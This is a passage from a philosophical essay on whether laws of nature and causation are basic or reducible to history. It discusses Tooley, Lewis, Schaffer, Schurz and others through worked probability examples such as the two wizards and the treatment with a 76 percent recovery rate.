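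Ben could answer that a law must treat similar stones the same way. Then only two such laws are possible, that all released stones fall and that they all hover, and the probability that every stone falls is one half. This helps him only because he has assumed that whatever is basic is orderly. A reductionist who assumes instead that history is probably orderly gets the same result, and Chen thinks each side needs some such assumption about simplicity.

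Another question is how the law affects the stones. David Armstrong, a leading defender of basic laws, took a law to be a relation of "necessitation" between properties, such as being released and falling. Schaffer asks whether this relation could exist while released stones hovered. If it could, it does not explain why they fall. If it could not, it is a basic necessity, and Schaffer thinks every necessity needs a basis in what actually happens. Lewis remarked that calling the relation "necessitation" no more enables it to bring anything about than being called "Armstrong" gives a man strong biceps. Ben can accept that his law is a basic necessity, since he never claimed otherwise. But he then explains the falling by positing something whose nature is to make stones fall, much as Chatton posited something whose nature was to make the fire heat the wood.

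### One fact or endlessly many

In *Humean Reductionism*, Tooley gives a different argument for basic laws, which concerns evidence. We have seen only a finite number of stones fall, but a law covers a potentially infinite number. Tooley suggests that if a law is merely a regularity, it is likely to break down somewhere.

The even spread over the number of falls shows the problem. After 100 falls, the probability that the next m stones will all fall is 101/(101 + m):

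- the next stone: 101/102, or about 0.99
- the next 100 stones: 101/201, or about 0.5
- the next million stones: 101/1,000,101, or about 0.0001

As m grows, the probability approaches zero. Someone with these priors can be nearly certain that the next stone will fall, yet also that not all stones fall. Tooley notes that Rudolf Carnap's system of inductive logic has the same consequence for every general law.

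Tooley's solution is to treat a law as one basic state of affairs, a relation between properties, rather than an endless conjunction of separate events. As a single fact, the law can have a reasonable prior. If we give the law that stones fall a prior of 0.01 and use the even spread for the remaining 0.99, its probability after 100 falls is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/101), or about 0.5. After 1,000 falls it is about 0.91, so a finite amount of evidence can make a law about infinitely many stones probable.

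However, the law guarantees that all stones fall, so "all stones fall" must be at least as probable as the law. A claim about infinitely many stones can therefore have a prior of 0.01, and a reductionist can give it that prior without mentioning a basic law. Tooley would call this ad hoc, since he thinks attempts to give general claims a prior above zero are not based on independently plausible principles. But a law does not have a prior above zero just because it is a single fact. One possible relation would link release to hovering, and infinitely many others would link it to falling at different rates. They cannot all have a prior of 0.01, so Tooley also needs a reason to favor some of them. Schwarz likewise argues in *Chen on our access to the physical laws* that primitivists need further principles to justify expecting observed regularities to continue.

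### Whether a summary can explain

Even if a reductionist may expect an orderly history, her opponents think her laws cannot explain anything in it. The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin objects that on her view the laws are what they are because of history, "rather than vice versa". On this view, each stone's fall is part of what makes it a law that stones fall. If the law then explained the fall, the fall would help to explain itself.

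Loewer (2019), in *Humean Laws and Explanation*, answers that there is no circle because the explanations are of two different kinds, scientific and metaphysical. A scientific explanation relates an event to its causes or a regularity to a more basic one. For example, a balloon burst because someone heated the air in it. A metaphysical explanation gives the more basic facts that something consists in, as when we say that a gas has a certain temperature because its molecules have a certain average energy. In Loewer's view, history explains metaphysically why something is a law, and the law helps to explain scientifically why one event followed another.

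Marc Lange replied that the two kinds of explanation are linked. If the rising temperature explains scientifically why the balloon burst, and the faster molecules explain metaphysically why the temperature rose, then the faster molecules also explain scientifically why the balloon burst. By the same principle, if a stone's fall helps to explain a law metaphysically, it also helps to explain scientifically whatever the law explains, including the fall itself. Loewer accepts the principle for causes but not for laws. Whatever makes up a cause takes part in the causing, but for a reductionist a law describes events and does not cause them. He thinks Lange's argument is persuasive only to people who already believe that laws govern events somewhat as causes do.

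This is a fair answer to Maudlin, but it would not work against every circle. Nina Emery argues that laws explain their instances *metaphysically*, which would make both steps metaphysical. Loewer denies that laws make their instances happen in that sense and regards the idea as another leftover from belief in divine decrees. Lange (2023) has since argued that there is another circle in which both steps are metaphysical, and Loewer's distinction alone could not remove it.

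A reductionist must also say why laws explain things and accidents do not. Tooley suggests that there may be some radius such that no sphere of that size ever contains only electrons. This could be true without being a law, and it would poorly explain why a particular sphere contains something else. Lewis's followers can say that including this fact would lengthen the summary of history without making it much more informative. Newton's laws, by contrast, let us derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion and much else. Loewer takes this as his model of how a summary explains things, by showing that many regularities follow from a few.

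The reductionist leaves the few most basic regularities unexplained. The blog post *Do laws explain regularities?* suggests that reductionists should deny that laws explain the regularities they summarize, since only someone who thinks that laws produce events has a reason to believe that laws explain them. Ben can explain the most basic regularities by citing basic laws, but he cannot explain those laws, so he explains one more thing than the reductionist does and also has one more thing left unexplained.

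### Physics without causes

So far the argument has been about laws. Anyone who applies it to Cora's relation needs a reason to think that science also requires causes, which Russell denied.

A ball in the air illustrates one of his reasons. At noon it is 20 meters up and rising at 10 meters per second. If we ignore air resistance and round gravitational acceleration to 10 meters per second squared, its height in meters t seconds after noon is 20 + 10t − 5t². That puts it at 25 meters one second after noon and at 5 meters one second before. We can calculate the earlier height from the ball's height and velocity at noon as easily as the later one. Nothing in the formula marks one moment as the cause of another, although we think of causes as coming before their effects and of effects as depending on their causes.

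Russell also doubted that causes could be repeatable events with regular effects. "Throwing a stone at a window breaks it" is too vague for an exact science. As physicists add the details they need for an exact prediction, the description becomes so complicated that nothing is likely to fit it twice. Linford discusses a related difficulty, that causes are usually local. For example, the American Senate in 1855 had more to do with the Civil War than events near Saturn's moon Titan in 1700 did. But in relativistic physics, an event is fixed by everything in the region from which light could have reached it, and the equations do not single out one part of that region as the cause.

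Schaffer relied on Russell's observation when he argued that causation is not basic because science can do without it. One reply is that the world may contain things that science leaves out. Schaffer admits that there could also be witches and vital forces, but he doubts it. He thinks that if Cora proved that causation did not reduce, Russell would be right to eliminate it as "a relic of a bygone age". A primitivist could also say that the equations describe causal relations without using the word "cause". Perhaps causation can run in both directions, as when two books lean against each other and hold each other up. Linford answers that such cases are rare in ordinary causation, while in fundamental physics the dependence is usually symmetric and never runs in only one direction.

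Russell's observation challenges Cora's view but gives Ben's little support. The formula for the ball's height contains neither "cause" nor "it is a basic law that". A physicist can use the formula in the same way whether she thinks it governs the ball or summarizes what balls do.

In *The Metaphysics of Causation*, Norton (2022) goes further and argues that philosophical theories of causation have added no facts to those that science discovers. He accepts that there are connections in the world, such as electric fields setting currents in motion. His argument is a dilemma. The demand that a science conform to cause and effect either restricts what the science may say about the facts or does not. If it does, philosophers should be able to state a restriction that holds in every science, and Norton thinks their attempts have all failed. For example, Newton called it absurd that one body could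 act on a distant one with nothing in between, but his own theory of gravity became the standard example of such action. In the nineteenth century, many people identified causation with determinism, but quantum theory in its standard form is not deterministic.

If requiring processes to be causal restricts nothing, calling a process "causal" only labels it. Such labels can still be useful. Florists sell more plants by dividing them into flowers and weeds, although the division has no basis in botany. Norton prefers to use "cause" for processes that people can manipulate, and knowing which processes those are is very useful to a doctor.

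The historical half of this argument is good evidence against anyone who claims to know, before doing any physics, what causes must be like, but Cora does not claim this. She can agree that her relation restricts no science and still say that it is a fact, because a fact need not limit physics. Norton's dilemma does not refute her, but it leaves the relation with no role in science.

### Why things do not begin at random

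Some philosophers have thought that causes play a more basic role. Thomas Hobbes argued that if things could begin to exist without causes, they would have as much reason to begin at one time as at another. The theologian Jonathan Edwards added that nothing would determine which kinds of thing appeared, whether "stones or stars, or beasts, or angels". The logician Arthur Prior found it incredible that uncaused things would all turn out to be of the same sort. Things do not appear at random, so perhaps something like Cora's relation prevents it.

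Linford replies that philosophers can accept that treatments cause recoveries, deny that causation is part of fundamental physics, and still explain why things do not begin to exist at random. They can appeal to constraints that are not causes. For example, the total electric charge never changes, so an electron cannot appear alone. An electron and a positron, which has the opposite charge, could appear together because their charges add up to zero. Similarly, no two electrons can be in the same quantum state, which is why stars in a certain range of masses stop collapsing and become white dwarfs.

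One of Linford's examples comes from Newton's physics, which has no speed limit. Five or more particles attracting one another by gravity can fly off to infinity in a finite time. The laws work equally well in reverse, so particles could also arrive from infinity without warning. In relativity, the structure of spacetime prevents this by ruling out speeds faster than light. Physicists often call this structure "causal structure", so a critic might say that it is causal. Linford answers that it limits which events can depend on which, and that such dependence need not be causal.

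These explanations all rely on laws or on the structure of spacetime. They show how to do without basic causation, but not without basic laws. If laws only summarize history, the worry about random beginnings becomes the coincidence argument again, as Linford acknowledges. He also points out that causes would not guarantee order. Work on a pile of wood produces a house only because certain lawlike connections hold, and under other connections the same work would produce something else. Cora's 3,000 causings raise the same problem. Unless a law connects them, it is a further coincidence that they all follow doses of the same drug.

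### Causes as an explanation of correlations

The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Alexander Gebharter defend causation as a scientifically useful concept. They compare it to force in Newton's physics, which physicists do not define in terms of anything they can observe. The term "force" gets its meaning from a theory, and the theory's success is the reason to believe in forces. According to *Causality and Unification* (Schurz 2015), the razor counts against positing a separate causal power behind every regularity, because such powers would only duplicate the regularities. Causes are worth positing because they explain why some correlations disappear, and others appear, when we hold a further factor fixed.

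A barometer and a storm illustrate the first pattern, which Schurz calls screening off. Suppose that atmospheric pressure is low on half of all days. On those days, the barometer reads "low" with a probability of 0.9 and there is a storm with a probability of 0.8. On the other days, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. At any given pressure, the reading and the storm are independent. Across all days, the probability of a storm is 0.74 when the barometer reads "low" and 0.26 when it does not. But on days with low pressure, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whatever the barometer reads.

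Schurz calls the opposite pattern linking up. We can't infer the height of the sun from the height of a tower alone. But if we already know that the tower's shadow is long and then learn that the tower is short, we can infer that the sun is low.

Schurz argues that causal connections with a direction are the best explanation of both patterns. The pressure affects both the barometer and the storm, so the barometer and the storm vary together only because the pressure varies. The tower and the sun both affect the shadow, but effects do not influence their causes, so the tower and the sun are independent until we hold the shadow fixed. If we posited a direct connection behind every correlation, we would connect the barometer to the storm and could not explain why their correlation vanishes when the pressure is held fixed.

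Schurz also asks whether any data could refute this theory. Its core consists of two axioms. According to one, every correlation comes from a path of causal connections. According to the other, every direct cause makes some difference to the probability of its effect when the effect's other direct causes are held fixed. Schurz and Gebharter proved that these axioms alone are compatible with any data whatever, because one can always add unobserved factors. The theory becomes testable only with further principles:

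| Principles | Data that would refute them |
|---|---|
| Core axioms alone | None |
| Core, and causal influences never cancel out exactly | Three factors that are independent in pairs, although each pair becomes correlated when the third is fixed |
| The same, and causes come before effects | Two correlated events that become independent when we fix an event later than both |
| The same, and no influence travels faster than light | Two correlated events that become independent when we fix an event that could not have influenced either at or below the speed of light |
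| Core, and people can intervene on each factor separately | Two correlated factors, not in a causal loop, each of which responds to interventions on the other |

Schurz and Gebharter established the results about cancelling and time order, partly from theorems by other researchers, and Schurz added those about light and interventions. The principle about cancelling has exceptions. For example, suppose that two fair coins are tossed and a lamp lights up only if they match. The lamp is independent of each coin taken alone, but any two of the three become correlated when we fix the third, which is the pattern that the principle forbids. If the second coin instead lands heads with a probability of 0.6, the lamp lights with a probability of 0.6 when the first coin lands heads and 0.4 when it lands tails, and the forbidden pattern disappears. Schurz concludes that the principle is very probably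 true of any system subject to small disturbances, but not always true.

The result about interventions is the most useful answer to Norton, because it does not depend on the principle about cancelling and experimenters can test it in a laboratory. Norton could reply that the testable content comes from the added principles, while the general idea of causation has none. Schurz admits that the general idea has no testable content by itself, but neither does Newton's law that total force equals mass times acceleration, since one can always invent forces to fit how bodies move. That law became testable when physicists added others, such as the law of gravitation. Schurz concedes that adding testable content to the theory of causation is harder than adding it to Newton's law, and yields less.

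If Schurz is right, "cause" is a useful undefined concept, and scientists have a reason to keep it in their ideology. That does not make causation basic in Cora's sense, because Schurz's theory leaves open how a causal connection is physically realized. His explanation also works best when a system is described incompletely. If the pressure, the barometer and the storm each fixed the other two exactly, holding any one fixed would fix all three, and we could no longer identify the pressure as the common cause from the correlations. Schurz replies that real systems have many small independent disturbances that our models leave out. This fits the view of the philosophers Linford defends, who find causes in large-scale descriptions of the world but not in fundamental physics.

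Schurz argues that causation is more than a pattern of correlations, because different causal structures can produce the same pattern. For example, pressure would also screen off the barometer from the storm if the barometer affected the pressure and the pressure affected the storm. But a reductionist can use more of history than the correlations among these three factors. She can point out that forcing the barometer's needle down has never brought on a storm.

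## Whether chancy cases show that causation is basic

A reductionist can usually find something in history that distinguishes a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect, as with the storm and the barometer. This is harder when an effect occurs and two possible causes were present, each with only a chance of producing it. Several philosophers think that history and the laws don't determine which one caused the effect. If they are right, Cora has found something that Ben's theory leaves out.

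### Causing without making inevitable

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe laid the groundwork for this argument in her 1971 lecture *Causality and Determination* (reprinted in Sosa and Tooley's 1993 anthology *Causation*). She said that philosophers since Aristotle had almost always assumed that a cause makes its effect inevitable, or that every case of causing is an instance of an exceptionless generalization. On either view, if an effect occurs in one case but not in another that looks the same, the two cases must differ in some relevant way.

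Anscombe denied that a cause must necessitate its effect. She thought all causing has in common that effects "derive from, arise out of, come of, their causes", as a child comes from its parents, and one thing can come from another without having had to. Suppose a man has a single contact with someone who has a contagious disease and then falls ill with it. He concludes that he caught it from that person, but a doctor asked beforehand whether he would catch it could only have said "maybe".

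The doctor may not know all the relevant conditions, but Anscombe argued that people understand what it means to catch a disease from someone without first settling whether such conditions exist. She also borrowed an example from the physicist Richard Feynman that does not depend on ignorance. Someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter placed near radioactive material, so that a certain reading will set off the bomb. Nothing determines whether the counter will reach that reading, but if the bomb explodes, there is no doubt about what caused the explosion. Anscombe called such a cause "non-necessitating" because it can fail to produce its effect even when nothing interferes with it. She added that earlier conditions can determine an event before it happens, but they have not caused it until it happens.

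Ben can accept all of this, since his own law describes a cause that can fail. He only has to replace "made the effect inevitable" with "made the effect more probable".

### Chances and causes

Lewis (1986) developed a view of this kind in *Postscripts to "Causation"*. Roughly, one event causes another if the second would have been much less probable without the first. If you connect a bomb to a randomizer and the bomb goes off, you caused the explosion, even if you set the randomizer to a very low chance, because the explosion would have been far less probable without your act. Lewis measured the difference as a ratio, so a fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent counts as much as a fall from 100 percent to 10 percent.

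However, a cause can also lower the chance of its effect. Lewis imagined two systems that can produce the same result, one much more reliable than the other, with chances of success of, say, 0.9 and 0.4. The reliable system is running when somebody throws a switch that turns it off and starts the unreliable one, which happens to work. Throwing the switch lowered the chance of the result from 0.9 to 0.4, yet it caused the result. Lewis dealt with this by breaking the process into steps. Throwing the switch made some intermediate event in the unreliable system more probable. By the time that event occurred, the reliable system was off, so the event made the result more probable.

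Lewis considered an effect that had a chance of 88 percent, and would have had a chance of 3 percent without a certain earlier event. He held that the earlier event was definitely a cause, though a chancy one. An objector says that it was only *probably* a cause, since the effect might have happened anyway, and the earlier event might have raised its chance without helping to bring it about. On the objector's view, someone who knew the outcome and all the chances would still have one more fact to learn. Lewis replied that the objector is assuming a hidden feature of the world that settles what would have happened, and he called this assumption "a metaphysical burden quite out of proportion to its intuitive appeal".

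### The two wizards

Schaffer describes a case in which the extra fact seems hard to deny, and he considers it the most serious argument against his own view. Merlin and Morgana each cast a spell to turn a prince into a frog. Under the laws of their world, every spell has a 50 percent chance of success. The prince becomes a frog.

Suppose that the spells work independently, and that they act directly, with no intermediate events for Lewis to appeal to. The prince escapes only if both spells fail, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so his chance of becoming a frog was 0.75. A primitivist divides this 0.75 into three possibilities:

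- only Merlin's spell works: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- only Morgana's spell works: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- both spells work: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Given that the prince is a frog, each possibility has a probability of 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. All three have the same history and the same laws. If they really are different, history and the laws do not determine what caused what.

Suppose two wizards each cast a spell with an independent 0.5 chance of changing a prince, and the prince changes. If causation is basic, there seem to be three equally likely possibilities: the first spell caused the change, the second did, or both did. Reductionists such as Hall and Paul (2013), in *Metaphysically Reductive Causation*, hold that there is only one possibility, in which both wizards cast their spells and the prince changes. On their view, the 0.75 chance of this outcome is not divided among three causal possibilities.

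Schaffer replies, much as he did about the lone electron, that these are three descriptions of one situation. He calls the mistake reification, or taking a concept for a thing. He asks how the three are supposed to differ, and finds that the alleged difference "seems to float on nothing". In his view, both spells turned the prince into a frog, because each independently raised the chance of it.

Schaffer then changes the story to rule out this answer. When two spells both work, the frog is extra green and has an extra-long tongue. The prince has become an ordinary frog, so the spells did not both work. A primitivist now gives Merlin and Morgana each a probability of one half of having caused the change. Schaffer says that one of the spells caused it, but that it is indeterminate which. He thinks this is acceptable because, on his view, only history is fundamental, and history remains determinate.

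The claim that one of the spells did it, but that there is no fact about which, resembles claims people accept about boundaries, though it may sound contradictory. For example, a boulder in the dip between two peaks belongs to one mountain or the other, even if nothing settles which. A primitivist will reply that people decide where one mountain ends and the next begins, but they don't decide what Merlin caused.

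The charge of reification does not explain why the intuition is so strong here, since we often describe one thing in several ways without imagining several things. Anscombe's example suggests a better explanation. If a man catches a disease after meeting two people who have it, we assume that he caught it from one of them in particular, or from both. We are right, because germs passed to him from somebody, and a full enough history would include them. Nearly every case in which we ask "which one did it?" is like this, so we would naturally expect the same even in a story that rules out anything like germs. If a spell that works gives off a small flash, however, the three possibilities have different histories and are compatible with reductionism.

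### Why the chance is three-quarters

A primitivist can also argue that separate causings explain why the chance was 0.75. Woodward (1990) relies on an idea of this kind in *Supervenience and Singular Causal Statements*. He discusses two factors that act independently and can each cause the same effect. If the first causes it with probability P₁ and the second with probability P₂, the chance that at least one causes it is P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂. For the wizards, this is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75.

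Woodward points out that the formula would not hold if P₁ were the amount by which the first factor raised the chance of the effect. Merlin's spell raises the prince's chance of becoming a frog from 0 to 0.5 when Merlin acts alone, but only from 0.5 to 0.75 when Morgana has already cast hers. The probability that Merlin's spell *causes* the change is 0.5 in both situations. Woodward thinks that such stability across circumstances is characteristic of causes and laws, and that a law should therefore give the probability with which one thing causes another.

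But a reductionist can describe the same stability without mentioning causes. Each spell halves the chance that the prince will stay a prince. The chance falls from 1 to 0.5 with one wizard and to 0.25 with two, and it would fall to 0.125 with three. This rule gives the same figures as Woodward's formula. Woodward can say that the rule holds because the causings are independent of one another, but he has to assume their independence, just as the reductionist has to assume the rule.

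Woodward also appeals to the way people investigate causes. A seriously ill patient recovers after taking a drug that sometimes works, but a few such patients recover without help. To show that the drug was responsible, investigators have to rule out a spontaneous recovery. Similarly, classical physics gives a container of water a tiny chance of freezing spontaneously. When water in a freezer turns to ice, we reject that explanation because it is so improbable, not because it makes no sense. In civil lawsuits over injuries, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant's action more likely than not caused the harm, not just that it raised the probability of harm.

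These habits suggest that people think there is a fact about which cause was responsible. They are weaker evidence that history leaves this fact out, because patients' bodies contain many details that doctors never see. Woodward thinks that in some quantum cases there is probably no fact about whether the effect would have occurred without a given cause, and that we learn this from physics. *Analysing Causality* (2010) argues more generally that claims about what would have happened in a chancy system need not be true or false. If that is right, Cora should not explain "Merlin's spell alone did it" as meaning that the prince would have been safe without Merlin. She would have to take the difference between her three possibilities as basic.

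### Seventy-six recoveries in a hundred

In one of Tooley's cases, a recovery is either caused by a treatment or has no cause at all. Suppose it is a law that Ben's treatment causes recovery with a probability of 0.75, but over the long run 76 percent of treated patients recover. Among a hundred patients, one extra recovery could easily be chance. But among a million, the law would lead us to expect 750,000 recoveries, give or take a few hundred, and there are 760,000.

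The obvious conclusion is that the law's figure should be 0.76. Tooley describes two kinds of evidence that could outweigh it. The law with 0.75 might follow from a simple, powerful and well-confirmed theory, while a law with 0.76 did not. There might also be excellent independent evidence that patients sometimes recover without any cause, and do so at the right rate to make up the difference. The rate would have to be 4 percent. If 4 percent of untreated patients recover spontaneously, and so do 4 percent of those whose treatment fails, the total for treated patients is

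0.75 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.75 + 0.01 = 0.76.

On average, the treatment caused 75 of every 76 recoveries among treated patients, and the other one had no cause. Yet all 76 patients could have been exactly alike in every non-causal respect, and the same laws applied to them. In *Humean Reductionism*, Tooley adds that treating chances or powers as basic would not help, because all 76 patients had the same chances and powers. He concludes that causal relations are basic.

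The argument needs three premises:

- There can be laws that give only probabilities.
- An event can occur without a cause, even in a patient who has just taken a treatment that often causes events of that kind.
- Laws can themselves mention causing, so that "the treatment causes recovery with a probability of 0.75" can state a law.

Ben already accepts laws of chance, and he has no obvious reason to think uncaused recoveries are impossible, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise. If laws mention only treatment and recovery, Ben can say that treated patients have a 0.76 chance of recovering and untreated patients a 0.04 chance. Those figures don't imply that one recovery in 76 is different from the rest.

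### Whether a law may mention causing

Tooley defends this premise with a point about logic. A simpler law, without chances, might be that anyone who takes a certain pill at noon is asleep by one o'clock. This is logically equivalent to saying that anyone who is not asleep by one o'clock did not take the pill at noon. If we could turn a statement into a causal law just by putting "it is a causal law that" in front of it, we could do the same to any equivalent statement. Being awake at one o'clock would then prevent people from having taken the pill an hour before. The problem disappears if the law is that taking the pill *causes* sleep. Georg Henrik von Wright, another contributor to the anthology, makes the same point by noting that the absence of a flood does not cause the absence of rain, although heavy rain may cause flooding.

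This shows that causing has a direction and that an "if … then" statement does not, but it doesn't show that the direction is basic. Ben can say that the two statements about the pill express a single law, and that the direction comes from something else, such as which event happened first, though von Wright doubted that the order of events in time would be enough. Ben can even use the word "causes" in his laws if he can define it. But suppose he follows Lewis and defines it as making an event much more probable. The treatment raised every patient's chance of recovery from 0.04 to 0.76, so by this definition it caused all 76 recoveries, and Tooley's law is false. The law can be true only if causing a recovery is more than making it much more probable before it happens.

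Anyone who accepts Tooley's description of the case has therefore already rejected Ben's view. That alone doesn't make the argument circular, since every counterexample describes something that the opposing theory rules out. But an opponent needs some reason to believe that the case, as described, is possible. Beebee (2000) argues that two similar thought experiments, in which intuitions about a remote possible world conflict with reductionism about laws, do not refute reductionism.

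Tooley thinks he has supplied a reason, because the people in his story have good evidence for the law that the treatment has a 0.75 chance of causing recovery. But Ben can account for their evidence with a different law, that the treatment cuts the chance of staying ill by three-quarters. That chance is 0.96 without treatment, so it is 0.24 with treatment, which leaves a 0.76 chance of recovery. Ben's law uses the same figure as Tooley's, is just as simple, and could follow from a similar theory. It also makes the same predictions if the rate of spontaneous recovery changes. The evidence Tooley describes therefore does not favor his law over Ben's, which doesn't mention causing.

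Tooley has another case that doesn't require uncaused events. In it, each of two drugs always causes either a rash or a fever, but never both. A patient takes the two drugs together and gets a rash and a fever. It seems that either the first drug caused the rash and the second the fever, or the other way round. Schaffer's first answer to the wizards, that both causes were responsible for the effect, would break the laws here, because each drug would then cause both symptoms.

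Tooley considers two replies. The first is that the drugs caused nothing on this occasion, but this conflicts with the laws, which require each drug to cause something. The second is that each drug caused "a rash or a fever" without causing either in particular. Tooley objects that this confuses words with events. We can join two descriptions with "or", but the patient has a rash and a fever, and no third condition that is a rash-or-fever. His objection is sound, but Schaffer's second answer avoids it, because Schaffer can say that one of the two pairings holds and that it is indeterminate which, without needing a rash-or-fever event.

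### Carroll and the demand for something underneath

The philosopher John Carroll has defended similar conclusions since 1994, when he argued that the non-causal, non-lawlike facts do not determine the laws and drew still stronger conclusions about causation (Carroll 1994). His later survey, *Anti-Reductionism* (Carroll 2010), defines anti-reductionism as the view that causation cannot be analyzed in non-causal terms. Only some anti-reductionists also say that causal facts can differ when all the non-causal facts are the same. Cases like the wizards are arguments for this bolder claim.

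Philosophers used to want a definition of causation that did not mention laws, chances or what would have happened otherwise, because those notions seemed as puzzling as causation itself. *Anti-Reductionism* describes how they later came to allow all three. The wizards case is a problem even for these looser definitions. If there really are three possibilities in that case, the laws and the chances are the same in each, so no definition that mentions only history, laws and chances could distinguish them.

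In *Nailed to Hume's Cross?*, Carroll also responds to the complaint that nothing underlies such differences. He discusses only laws, but his answer applies to causation as well. Every philosopher takes something as basic, and nothing underlies whatever is basic, including Schaffer's history. This is a good reply to the charge that Cora's relation is unintelligible, but it doesn't settle the objection from Occam's razor, because Schaffer can reply that it is better to have one basic thing than two.

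Carroll does not regard everything he refuses to reduce as basic. He analyses laws as the regularities that nature causes, and coincidences as things that have no cause. He treats "cause" here as nearly the same notion as "because". If he is right, laws depend on causation, which reverses the usual order. Woodward similarly says that once we have to recognize particular causal connections, mentioning laws as well begins to look superfluous. If causings can replace the law, Cora could improve her score by dropping Ben's basic law and keeping only "causes" as an undefined concept.

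### A world without chance

Tooley also has an argument that would work in a deterministic world. The version in *Humean Reductionism* describes a world that contains only two identical spheres, Castor and Pollux, which are joined by a rod and circle each other forever under Newton's laws. They always have the same size, the same mass and the same distance from each other.

Tooley holds that an earlier and a later stage are stages of the same thing because of a causal connection between them. On this view, Castor in the morning causes Castor in the afternoon in a way that it does not cause Pollux in the afternoon, although it does affect Pollux through the rod. He then asks what non-causal difference this could rest on. In the afternoon the two spheres have exactly the same properties, and the same amount of time has passed since the morning for both.

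Tooley's world is meant to rule out the natural answer, that Castor follows a continuous path through space from morning to afternoon. In this world, the only basic relations between things at different times are causal relations and relations of earlier and later, so there is no basic fact about how far a place at noon is from a place at one minute to noon. Photographs taken at these two moments would each show two spheres and a rod, but they would not show which sphere in the later photograph was Castor.

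Tooley gives a reason for thinking such a world is possible. Nobody directly perceives the distance between where one thing is now and where another was a minute ago. We work it out by using something that lasts, such as the walls of a room, as a frame of reference. But then we have to explain what makes these the same walls as a minute ago. Explaining this in terms of distances across time would be circular, and Tooley thinks we have to explain it in terms of causes instead.

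Schaffer can reject the world Tooley describes, because a reductionist who takes spacetime as basic already has relations between places at different times. Physics gives this reply some support. Newton's laws concern acceleration, which depends on where a thing is at different moments, so it is unclear how the spheres could be circling if only causation connected those positions. The reductionist could also deny that sameness over time consists in causation. Tooley has a version without space, in which two immaterial minds have the same thoughts at every moment, but many reductionists will doubt that such minds are possible. The argument doesn't depend on an intuition about which of two causes was responsible, but it relies on other claims that are at least as controversial.

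A world like this also raises a problem about the direction of causation. A film of the spheres run backwards would show the same kind of motion, so nothing in the arrangement of events distinguishes the direction from cause to effect from its reverse. Tooley infers that a reductionist must define the direction of causation by the direction of time, and must then take the direction of time as basic. This would add a primitive to the reductionist's theory, but the primitive would not be a causal relation.

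### The price of each view

Ben has to accept that some questions that sound clear have no answer. If a million people take the treatment, he can report that 760,000 recovered, about 720,000 more than would be expected without it. These are the figures a hospital needs. But if someone asks how many of the 760,000 recovered spontaneously, Cora answers that about 10,000 particular people did. Ben has to reply either that the treatment helped to cause every recovery or that there is no fact about which ones it caused. Both answers are odd, though neither is contradictory.

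Cora has to accept facts that nobody could ever discover. In the wizards' world, someone who knew all of history, every law and every chance would still give each of her three possibilities a probability of one third. She cannot say that the extra fact explains the prince's change, because the change was equally probable without it. Her only evidence for the fact is her conviction that the three possibilities are different. Schaffer, in his argument from method, denies that this is enough to outweigh economy. Whether it is depends on how much an extra posit should count against a theory, which nobody knows how to calculate.

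Even if the three possibilities are real, Cora still faces Chatton's difficulty, because the possibilities might differ in whose power brought about the change rather than in any basic relation between a spell and its effect.

The scope of reductionism also matters. Schaffer intends his to hold in every possible world, so a single world where history and the laws don't determine all the causal facts would refute it. A more cautious reductionist could limit her claim to the actual world. She could then admit that Merlin might have acted alone in some world of magic, and still hold that history and the laws determine all the causal facts in ours. Sosa and Tooley raise a difficulty that would apply to her as well, because it is plausible that causation has the same nature in every possible world. If it does, and causation is basic in the wizards' world, then it is basic in ours, even if nothing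 here ever happens by chance.

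## Whether the evidence calls for chance or for hidden causes

The wizards' spells were chancy by stipulation, but stipulation can't settle whether a real treatment is chancy. Ben's law of chance and the hidden enzyme both fit the hospital's count, and both add something to the record of who recovered. Applying the razor therefore requires working out which addition is unnecessary.

### A hidden number in place of a chance

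We can easily replace a chance with a hidden variable. Suppose each patient has an unobserved number, U, and these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The treatment cures a patient exactly when U is below 0.75, so a patient whose number is 0.31 is certain to recover and one whose number is 0.90 is certain not to. Three quarters of the numbers are below 0.75, so doctors who cannot see U should expect any given patient to recover with a probability of 0.75. If the patients' numbers are also independent of one another, this theory gives the same probabilities as Ben's law for groups too. For example, both give a probability of about 0.42 that exactly three patients in a ward of four recover.

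The method works for much more than one treatment. *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) states a general result about diagrams that show which variables cause which. Suppose the probabilities satisfy the Markov condition, which means that once we hold a variable's direct causes fixed, it is independent of everything except its own effects. Then there is a set of deterministic rules, with the same causal structure, that would produce the same probabilities, with all the uncertainty coming from hidden inputs like U.

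Neither theory is obviously simpler. Ben adds a law and the concept of chance. The hidden-variable theory replaces these with an exact law, the concept of a patient's hidden number, and the numbers themselves, one for each patient who takes the treatment. Someone who counts only kinds of thing, as Lewis did, will not mind even a million of these numbers, but someone who counts individuals, as Nolan did, may prefer Ben's single law.

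The hidden-variable theory also has to assume that the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because if they were all below 0.5, every patient would recover. If a determinist explains the even spread by saying that each patient was equally likely to get any number, she has only moved the chance to an earlier time. She can avoid this by treating the spread as a plain fact about history, but then she has no explanation for a pattern among a million numbers, just as Ben has none for his law.

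### Whether chance is itself basic

Replacing chance with a hidden variable removes a primitive only if chance was one. Tooley argues that it must be, at least for anyone who believes in statistical laws. Suppose it is a law that events of a certain type have a one-half probability of a certain outcome. *Humean Reductionism* points out that the actual proportion with that outcome could still be anything from zero to one, although it becomes more likely to be close to one half as the number of events grows. An exceptionless law, by contrast, requires a regularity in history. Tooley concludes that a statistical law cannot consist in history unless history includes "objective, ontologically ultimate, single-case chances", which he thinks a follower of Hume should not want to include.

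A run of results can be compatible with a law but unlikely under it. If twenty patients take Ben's treatment and none recovers, his law could still be true, but the probability of this result under it is (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Any sensible doctor would give up the law. Tooley can agree, since his argument concerns what makes a statistical law true, not how we find out whether it is true.

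Lewis's answer for reductionists is that the best summary of history may include probabilities. "Each patient has a chance of 0.75" is far shorter than a list of a million outcomes but still very informative about what to expect. On this view, history fixes the chances, so they are not basic.

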